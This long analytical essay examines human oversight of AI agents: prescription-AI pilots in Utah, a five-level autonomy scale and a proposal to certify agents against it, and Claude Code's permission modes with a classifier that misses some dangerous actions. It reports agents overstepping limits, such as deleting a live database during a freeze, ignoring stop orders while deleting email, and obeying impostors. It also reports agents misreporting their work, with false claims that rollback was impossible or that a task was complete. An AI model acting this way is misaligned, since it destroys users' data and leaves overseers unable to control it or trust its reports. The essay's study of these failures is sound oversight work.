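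Sampling also does little for the patients outside the sample. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a 10 percent sample will on average contain one of the ten. The other nine patients depend on weekly check-ins, reporting a side effect, or messaging one of the company's physicians. A random sample is therefore better for estimating how often the system goes wrong than for catching each mistake. A company with limited physician time could review some prescriptions at random and choose the rest from the cases that look riskiest.

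### The conditions for loosening control

According to ABC News, Nolla can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, 95 percent agreement between the system and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Requiring evidence before reducing oversight is sensible, but 100 patients provide little of it. If physicians disagree with exactly five of 100 prescriptions, the system passes, although the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10 percent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3 percent. With no events in 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6 percent, or about one patient in 170.

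Utah set stricter requirements for Legion Health, whose AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions, than for Nolla. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, physicians review the first 250 renewals before release and must agree with more than 98 percent of them. They review the next 1,000 after release. Psychiatric medicines carry greater risks than acne creams, which may justify the difference. But Legion's patients are already stable on a treatment that a psychiatrist chose, while Nolla's system chooses the treatment itself.

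Nolla also reports that, before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, who is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. The early results of Doctronic, another company with a Utah pilot, similarly came from its own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review. Nolla's agreement allows it to share anonymized patient data with state-vetted auditors, so outsiders could repeat the physicians' assessments.

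Physicians' agreement with the system is an ambiguous measure. A physician who sees the system's recommendation before deciding may agree because it is right or because seeing it influenced their choice. Having physicians record their own choice first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for overseers of agents, would separate these two reasons.

The published conditions include no test of the physicians, whose decisions are the standard for the system's 95 percent threshold. The first stage is the best time for a seeded test, since no prescription leaves without approval. The company could plant unsafe prescriptions, such as a cream for a patient who has reported an allergy to it, and block them from ever reaching a pharmacy. The share that physicians refused would be the kind of evidence Green wants before anyone relies on human review. It would also replace the guess in the sampling calculation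 that a reviewer notices half of all errors.

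## Five levels of autonomy for AI agents and the proposal to certify them

Utah's state office decides, stage by stage, how much one company's system may do before a physician reviews its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for any AI agent and a certificate that states the highest level at which a particular agent may operate.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, so it grades agents by the user's role. From the lowest level to the highest, the user is an operator (L1), a collaborator (L2), a consultant (L3), an approver (L4) or an observer (L5).

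### One research task at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level it has the same model, tools and computer, and it gets the same request for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1, the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarizes a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions during data analysis. It takes only actions that the user has requested or approved.

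At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user might do the data analysis and have the agent read the reports. Both then work at the same time and add their findings to a shared document, which the user can rewrite. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part of the work.

At L3, the agent does most of the planning and the work, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences along the way. For example, if the user sends a message asking to postpone the data analysis, the agent revises its plan. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the findings directly.

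An L4 agent lets the user see its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It chooses its own sources and datasets, and turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval. The user can specify some of these actions in advance. Before writing the report, the agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks for confirmation, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

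At L5, the agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log of its activity and shut it down with an emergency off switch, but cannot give it any other input. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as a sealed test environment or a task so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

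### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

They also distinguish autonomy from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at ExxonMobil, where a system repairs gaps in drilling data. When told to "find and fix data gaps", the system can locate a gap, diagnose the cause and start a job that fills in the missing data. The company rates it as capable of doing all this from a goal alone, but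 has a person approve consequential actions because a faulty repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data.

Zheng and colleagues object that the five levels come with no procedure for choosing among them. Under their own procedure, a company starts with what the system can do and decides whether the risk of letting it do so is acceptable. If not, the company lowers the permitted level. If the risk is too high even with a person in full control, the company does not deploy the system.

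Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept that autonomy and agency are separate dimensions but argue that they constrain each other in practice. The less a person is involved, the fewer errors they can correct, so a designer who raises an agent's autonomy usually has to restrict what the agent can act on. In one of their examples, an agent scans new legislation and posts briefings with almost no supervision, which is acceptable because it cannot change any official record. The designer still has a choice, as Feng and colleagues claim, but fewer of the options are sensible than their framework might suggest.

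### How the roles compare with the four degrees of control

The five roles form a ladder, while a person can hold any of the four degrees of control without the others. They therefore match only in part:

| User's role | Controls the agent must offer | Nearest degrees of control |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user does the planning, and invokes or approves each action | All four |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other and share a view of progress | Goal-setting control, output determination and approval of some steps |
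| L3, consultant | The user can give detailed feedback as well as simple approvals | Goal-setting control and approval of some steps, with indirect influence on the output |
| L4, approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Goal-setting control at the start, and approval of selected steps |
| L5, observer | Emergency off switch | Activation control, and the choice of task |

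The scale covers only part of goal-setting control. The user chooses the task at every level, but limits on what the agent may access or change fall under agency, which the levels don't measure. The levels therefore don't show how much damage an agent could do, and neither do Sheridan and Verplank's.

Activation control fits awkwardly too. Feng and colleagues list an off switch as a required control only at L5, presumably because they take one for granted at the other levels. An L4 agent that nobody could stop between approvals would still have every control they list for L4.

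Another difficulty is that the levels define the user as whoever makes the initial request. At the retailer, the director makes the request, but someone else answers the permission prompts. The agent looks like L5 to the director, who never hears from it during the run, and like L4 to the person answering the prompts.

The user may not be human. Suppose the director gives the cleanup to a planning agent, which passes it to a database agent with an L4 certificate. The database agent asks its user to approve the DELETE command, and the planning agent approves it. The database agent has behaved as an L4 agent should, but no person has seen the command. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a similar gap because it lets an agent at one level act after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation". A certificate would be evidence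 of human control only if it stated which approvals must come from a person.

### From autonomy case to certificate

Certification would begin with the developer and end with a decision by an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company:

1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The model for this is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting.
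2. The developer submits the autonomy case together with a working agent, deployed privately for testing.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests to see whether the agent's behaviour matches the case.
4. If it does, the outside body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both.
5. When the agent's specifications or environment change, the developer goes through the procedure again. This may be quicker if the change is minor.

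The certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database would invalidate it, and so would moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help people decide what to test. An examiner might focus on long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent, and on how an L2 or L3 agent decides when to ask for feedback. Certificates could also help developers who combine agents. A team of only L1 agents would stall waiting for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit them.

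An agent at a low level of autonomy is not necessarily safe. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do so is about as risky.

### The assisted evaluation

The outside body needs a way to determine an agent's level. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent completes tasks. These scores reveal little about how much an agent involves its user. Inspecting the agent's code is cheaper, but Feng and colleagues argue that it doesn't show how the agent and user interact.

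The proposed certification test is an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI can help the agent. The tester first chooses a success threshold, T, such as 95 percent of the tasks. The agent then attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches T, it is rated L5. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with the kind of help an L4 user gives, such as approvals and refusals. The next round adds the advice of an L3 consultant, and help keeps increasing until the agent reaches T. The tester then reviews the record of help and assigns the matching level.

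An agent could need five rounds of testing to qualify as L1. To save money, the tester can start at the level they expect, then give the agent less help if it succeeds or more if it fails.

### Needing help and asking for it

The evaluation finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, but this can be very different from the most autonomy the agent will take, which is what the certificate states.

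Suppose a tester gives two agents 100 copies of customer databases to clean and sets T at 95 correct results. The cautious agent's developer built its harness to pause for approval before every deletion. The unrestrained agent never asks for anything.

| | Cautious agent | Unrestrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results without help | 97, with the pause switched off | 60 |
| Correct results with approvals available | No further round | 60, because it never asks for approval |
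| Correct results with advice from the tester | No further round | 96 |
| Level according to the evaluation | L5 | L3 |
| Level at which it operates in use | L4 | L5 |

The cautious agent needs no help, but its developer built it to pause and ask before deleting anything. Its level depends on whether the tester leaves this pause on, which the proposal does not mention. If the tester switches it off to see what the agent can do alone, the agent qualifies as L5. If the tester leaves it on and nobody answers, the agent deletes nothing and fails every task. It then succeeds in the next round, when the tester approves its deletions, and correctly receives L4.

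The mistake about the unrestrained agent is more dangerous. The evaluation rates this agent L3 because it succeeds once the tester volunteers that customers who signed up in a shop have no email address. A retailer who sees an L3 certificate will expect the agent to consult someone, but it will delete records without asking. It is also the less competent of the two agents.

Feng and colleagues could reply that the person standing by should help only when the agent asks, since they write that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent". Under that rule, the unrestrained agent would fail every round and receive no level, which is better than a misleading one. But their step-by-step procedure has the user become more involved each time the agent fails, whether or not the agent asks for help.

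*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes real agents like the unrestrained one. They sent email, ran shell commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner.

Benchmarks for human-agent teamwork are not designed to catch the opposite case, in which a cautious agent can do the work alone but stops anyway. *HAS-Bench* (2026) excludes any task that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically without a person. This is reasonable for a study of whether human participation improves the work, but a certifier wants to know whether the agent will stop on such tasks.

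A better test would start from the level claimed in the autonomy case and try to make the agent exceed it. For an L4 claim, the tester could ignore the agent's requests in some runs and refuse them in others, then check whether any records disappeared. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* also starts from a stated level, but it requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark as autonomy rises.

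That 2026 proposal makes sense as a test of competence. If a certificate instead sets a maximum level of autonomy, lower levels are harder to justify. L1 is the hardest because the certificate has to rule out all four higher levels, whereas an L5 certificate rules out nothing.

How far a pause can be verified also depends on its kind. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the agent at a fixed point every time, from an escalation, where the agent judges that it should stop. An engineer can check whether every deletion has to pass through a checkpoint. An escalation depends on the model's judgement, so a tester needs many trials to estimate how often it fails. Interaction alone may not reveal which kind an agent has. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, concludes that users cannot tell from interaction whether code guarantees an agent's restraint, the model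 merely happens to show it, or it is absent by default.

### A successor in finance

Other researchers have adopted the five levels more readily than the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses the levels as its autonomy scale. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the certificate.

The closest successor comes from a working group at MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Like Feng and colleagues, whom they do not cite, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want a document that states how autonomously an agent may act. Their profile also states where the agent may work, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge or deploy them.

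A bank could compile a basic profile from its own documents and settings. For more assurance, the bank would test the agent, and for the highest level, an independent assessor would run the tests. The profile's overall rating is that of its weakest part, so if claims about the agent's autonomy are untested, independent tests of its permissions do not raise the rating.

Hsu and colleagues' main advance is to require evidence that people really review what they approve. An agent qualifies for their tier T2, where a person approves every material action, only if the approval logs show such review. Reviewers should take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent moves up to T3, whatever its settings. The draft also suggests testing reviewers with deliberately faulty proposals, which software would intercept before they could do harm.

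This shows a limit of Feng and colleagues' certificate, which an outside body would issue after testing a private copy of the agent. The testers can establish that the agent asks for approval, but not how the retailer's staff will respond to its requests in their third month. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider the deploying institution's own logs indispensable, even at the highest level of assurance. They have not yet established which patterns in a log indicate careful review, and the September 2026 draft has yet to be piloted.

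### Weekly updates and changed settings

If certification takes three weeks and the developer updates the agent every week, the agent will have changed three times by the time the certificate arrives. Quicker renewal for minor changes would help, but a change that looks minor, such as one new sentence in a prompt, could make an agent stop asking for approval.

Hsu and colleagues' sample profiles last for one month or until any material change, whichever comes first. Their scheme distinguishes between changes that void a profile, changes that require partial retesting, and changes that have no effect. They list where to draw these lines as an open research question.

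*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would instead tie each level to continuing evidence. An agent would lose its level automatically if repeated tests or results from real use worsened, for example after a model upgrade. This could keep pace with weekly updates, though only for behaviour that the tests measure. Someone would also have to decide what happens to a job in progress when an agent loses its certificate. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that its own certification design still lacks a formal protocol for recertification, emergency revocation and grace periods.

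Customers can change an agent's level without any update. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 products and found that most spanned more than one level. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, operate at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing them but at L5 once events such as a data change trigger them. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can change this setting.

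A certificate for Breeze would have to state L5 to cover every setting, so a customer who keeps the approvals on would learn very little from it. If it covered only the default settings, it would lapse as soon as a customer changed them. Hsu and colleagues suggest a third option for platforms on which customers or employees build their own agents. The platform's software would enforce a maximum level for every agent, and a single breach of that maximum would void the profiles of all the agents that rely on it. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one platform, so certifying each agent from scratch would be impractical.

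Certifiers would have little evidence to build on. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 products. Four products, including Breeze, run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the products, so these four may have undocumented stop controls. The original framework requires an agent at L5 to have a stop control.

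## Agents that broke standing instructions

Staufer and colleagues judged agents by their documentation, which describes how a product should behave. Two incidents and a laboratory study show how agents behaved after people told them what not to do. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. In February 2026, another agent deleted a researcher's email despite an order to wait, and kept going when she told it to stop. The first incident was a failure of goal-setting control, and the second was a failure of both goal-setting and activation control.

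### The SaaStr database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours building an app on Replit, whose coding agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces Lemkin's posts, gives the agent's standing directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr itself reports eleven warnings in capital letters.

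On the ninth day, the agent ran the command `npm run db:push` without asking. A command with this name often changes a database's structure to match the code, which can delete whole tables. The live database lost its records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and violated explicit instructions. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model produces an explanation of its conduct in the same way as any other text. The agent was also wrong about something much easier to check. It said that Replit could not roll back a database and that every version was gone, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described the feature.

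SaaStr's account offers a firmer explanation. Replit used one database for both development and live service, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin's team had assumed the two had separate databases. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze consisted only of Lemkin's messages to the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted live data, which he said "should never be possible". NDTV quotes him promising a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating development databases from live ones. It later released a planning mode in which, according to Tessl, the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

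According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read the live database through a read-only copy but cannot change it. This restriction would have protected Lemkin's live records from the agent's commands even without his eleven warnings. A risk remains when the user publishes the app, because Replit then applies any changes in the development database's structure to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the outcome depends on whether the user understands the warning. Replit shut down its older shared databases only on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

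The separation protects data but not code. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze, presumably because anyone who can switch the mode on can also switch it off.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, a field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a user's email, files and messaging apps. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks.

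Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness compresses a long conversation into a summary. She wrote that her original instruction to wait was lost during compaction, so the agent was left with only the task of cleaning up the inbox.

A screenshot shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly.

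OpenClaw's developers soon expanded the list of phrases that the harness treats as a stop order. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", even when followed by exclamation marks, and "do not do that" as an exact match. Earlier versions had therefore probably passed both messages to the model as ordinary text. The notes do not mention Yue.

The new rule is still strict, because the phrase has to be the whole message. Yue's 6:02 order, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases in the notes, although they also mention unspecified variants. A looser rule that made the agent halt at every "stop" would also halt it when its user asked it to stop a newsletter.

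### Six agents and twenty researchers

Both incidents became public because a user posted about them. *Agents of Chaos* instead observed six OpenClaw agents in a laboratory for two weeks. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with email, files and a shell. Each also had an owner, who configured it and had authority over it. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, and were encouraged to try to break them.

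Goal-setting control includes deciding whose instructions an agent follows, and the agents did badly at this. They carried out most requests from people other than their owner that did not look plainly harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal a social security number but then disclosed the whole email that contained it. In a more serious case, an agent accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

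The agents also reported work as complete when it was not. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it reset its entire email setup. It did this with the approval of the person who had sent the secret but without its owner's approval, and then reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the mail software and could still see the email on the provider's website. The same agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote.

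Such reports are dangerous because people act on them. SaaStr says the false message about rollback nearly prevented it from recovering its data. An overseer has to check the mailbox or database directly to know whether an agent has deleted something or stopped deleting.

The agents resisted other attempts. They refused to forge an email's sender or tamper with stored messages, and one rejected more than 14 variations on a fake administrator's order. But their behaviour was inconsistent. When a researcher asked two agents with the same model and owner to move a file, one refused and the other complied.

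*Agents of Chaos* gives no failure rate and was not designed to estimate one. The participants were looking for weaknesses and did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the published cases. The agents also had unrestricted shells, which a careful company would not allow.

The Replit and OpenClaw incidents are no better evidence of how often agents break instructions. Lemkin and Yue posted because something went wrong, while people whose agents obeyed them had no reason to post. Two failures in a thousand comparable runs would be alarming, but two in ten million might compare well with human staff. All three cases show that these failures are possible, which refutes any supplier's claim that an instruction in the prompt guarantees what an agent will do.

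### Two ways to forbid a deletion

The retailer's director could try to protect the customer records by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions:

`Do not delete any customer record until I approve it.`

Alternatively, the database administrator could create a new account for the agent and give it only these permissions:

`GRANT SELECT ON customers TO cleanup_agent;`

`GRANT INSERT ON proposed_deletions TO cleanup_agent;`

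With this account, the agent can read the customer table and add entries to a separate list of proposed deletions, but it has no permission to delete. If the model outputs the DELETE command anyway, the harness passes it on and the database returns a permission error. Someone with a different account can review the list and delete the real duplicates.

The director's instruction can affect the database only through the model, which can fail to follow it in several ways. Yue's instruction disappeared from the conversation. Lemkin's was probably still there, since he had repeated it so often, but the agent acted against it. *Agents of Chaos* describes a third failure, in which strangers' requests prevailed over the owner's interests. It calls this weakness structural, because a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell which words carry authority.

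OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating instructions in files that the harness adds to the model's input on every turn, so a rule written there should survive compaction. But the agent can edit those files, and the model can still misapply a rule it has just received.

The database blocks deletions whatever the model does, which also makes this control easier to verify. An inspector can read the account's permissions and try a deletion on a copy. Checking that the model follows the written instruction would take hundreds of test runs, repeated whenever the model changed.

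Some technical settings only look like limits. Agno's *Safe data access*, a guide for developers of data agents, recommends using an account without write permission and making each session read-only by default. The guide warns that the read-only setting can be changed and that the account's permissions are the real boundary. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent had no tool for deleting an email but still had a shell, and it did more damage with the shell than it would have done with the missing tool.

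The retailer therefore has to consider every way the agent could destroy data, not just the delete command. An agent with permission to overwrite records could blank every field of a customer's entry without deleting the entry. The retailer also has to keep the administrator's password where the agent cannot find it.

Enforced limits are also imprecise. A database can block every deletion, but it has no rule for separating duplicates from real customers. If the director wants the agent to finish the cleanup alone, the agent needs permission to delete, which would also let it delete the records of the 3,999 real customers with no email address. The administrator could cap deletions at 100 a day, which would limit the damage but not prevent it. To catch wrong deletions beforehand, the retailer needs a person to review them, either in a list like this one or through approval prompts.

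### What a stop command must reach

Yue's messages reached the conversation and still stopped nothing. The retailer could face a harder version of this problem. Suppose its agent does have permission to delete, has started a script that removes records one at a time, and has given half of the list to a second agent. A stop command then has to reach four things:

| Part | What the stop must do | What happens otherwise |
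|---|---|---|
| Model | End the current response and discard waiting messages | The model may request another deletion |
| Harness | Refuse to run any more tool calls | The next deletion goes through |
| Running processes | End scripts and commands already under way | The script keeps deleting after the conversation ends |
| Other agents | Stop every agent that this one has started | The second agent finishes its half of the list |

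The harness is the most important of these for an ordinary tool call, because it can block the call whether or not the model complies. A stop message sent only to the model is another instruction in the prompt. It has no effect until the model next reads the conversation, and the model may then misjudge it.

Commands in the same product can differ in what they stop. According to OpenClaw's documentation, typing `/stop` in the chat cancels the session's work, clears its queues and cancels the agents it has started. A narrower command that OpenClaw provides for other software can leave those agents running. If a cancellation is incomplete, OpenClaw reports an error, so the user knows to check for anything still running. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) describes a fix in June for a fault that made `/stop` useless during a long compaction.

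Background processes are easy to overlook. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent asked to monitor a file started two scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly warned that such scripts waste resources and are hard to stop later, but it left the first two running. In another case, two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days, and one of them created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

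The retailer's administrator can more reliably block access by withdrawing the account's database permissions, because every route to the customer records passes through the database. The database will then reject the next command from the model, the script or the second agent, provided they all use that account. Permissions that expire after an hour would have the same effect even if nobody noticed the problem. The draft text on autonomous weapons similarly accepts a timer in place of a deactivation signal.

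Engineers should test a stop command on a copy of the database with all four parts running, then count deletions for the next hour. If they only watch the chat window, they will see that the model has stopped writing, but the script may still be running.

### Why stopping does not undo

Stopping an agent prevents only the actions it has not yet taken, so the value of a stop depends on how the agent divides its work. If a script deletes ten records a second, the retailer loses 1,800 records during a three-minute delay but keeps the rest. In most databases, a single DELETE command removes either all the records it targets or none of them. The administrator can save every record by cancelling the command before it finishes, but deleting a few thousand records may take less than a second.

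Undoing an action requires a separate mechanism set up before the mistake. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots of an app's code, files, conversation and connected databases that the user can return to. However, Replit restores a live database as a whole, which can overwrite newer data. If the retailer discovers on Friday that the agent deleted 3,999 customers on Monday, restoring Monday's database would erase four days of new customers and corrections. It would be better to restore the old version separately and copy only the missing customers from it.

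Backups don't protect data from an agent that can delete them. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a server. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that the agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases from written descriptions. The commands deleted the live system and its backups.

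Some actions cannot be undone. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent acting on an impostor's orders emailed a false accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list, and people asked about it within minutes. The agent's owner could shut it down and send a correction, but could not take the message back.

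## Permission prompts in Claude Code

A harmful action that can't be undone has to be stopped beforehand. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to rely on users to do this through permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with checks by a second AI model, after a study in which people refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

### Modes and rules

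A user controls how often Claude Code asks by choosing a mode. Anthropic's documentation describes five main ones:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder, and other read-only commands | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Accept edits | The same, plus editing, moving and deleting files in the project folder | The user approves or refuses each one |
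| Plan | Reading and exploring | File edits wait until the user approves a written plan |
| Auto | Reading, and most file edits in the project folder | A classifier allows or blocks each one |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few still prompt, such as deleting the user's home folder |

Manual mode was originally the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges manual mode's main drawback: users can't leave a large task unattended because the agent will soon stop and wait for an answer.

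Users can also write rules. An allow-rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask-rule forces a prompt, and a deny-rule blocks the action in every mode, including bypass.

Allow-rules can permit far more than they appear to. The rule `Bash(npm test)` permits one shell command, which runs a project's tests. The rule `Bash(python:*)` looks as narrow but permits any Python program. If the retailer's operator had written this second rule, the agent could have run the faulty DELETE command from a Python script without a prompt.

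Such rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one. Anthropic does not specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about 48 percent or about 24 percent of users had rules that allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

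Many users had therefore stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed the default. For them, auto mode adds a check. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules so that the commands they cover go to the classifier. It restores the rules when the session leaves auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting or an administrator prevents it.

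Claude Code first applies the user's rules to each action, then allows reading and most edits in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks the action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons about them at greater length. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent.

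Adding the second stage also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. The first stage missed 6.6 percent of them, and the full system missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

Anthropic designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. As a result, neither the agent's explanations nor instructions hidden in a web page it reads can directly influence the classifier's decisions.

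This design would make the classifier less useful in the retailer's cleanup. The classifier would receive the director's request to remove duplicates and a command that appears to do so, but not the query results showing that 4,000 customers have no email address. It might still block the command as an irreversible change to a live database, but it would then block a correct version for the same reason.

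If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, the blocked action does not happen and the agent continues with its other work.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic based its case for the new default largely on a controlled study. Through a research vendor, it ran a seeded test on 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

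The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
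| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. So adding a person to review every command would have raised detection by only 0.6 percentage points.

A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses. These testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed (5 percent). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands were probably harder for both to recognize.

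Detection also depends on who makes the final decision. If testers had made it for every command the classifier blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, only the 137 commands that both the classifier and the tester rejected would have been stopped. Detection would have fallen from 89 percent to 13 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

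Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because even early on the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work, or they may not have understood the commands. A shorter queue of prompts would do little to fix either problem.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people accept fewer interruptions, so the study's design deserves scrutiny. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an operator protecting a live customer database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive.

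The swapped command may also have been easy for the classifier to catch. The classifier checks whether an action matches the user's request, and the swapped command replaced one from the tester's session, so it may have had little to do with the task. Agents that overreach in practice are usually trying to help, which makes their actions harder to tell apart from authorized ones.

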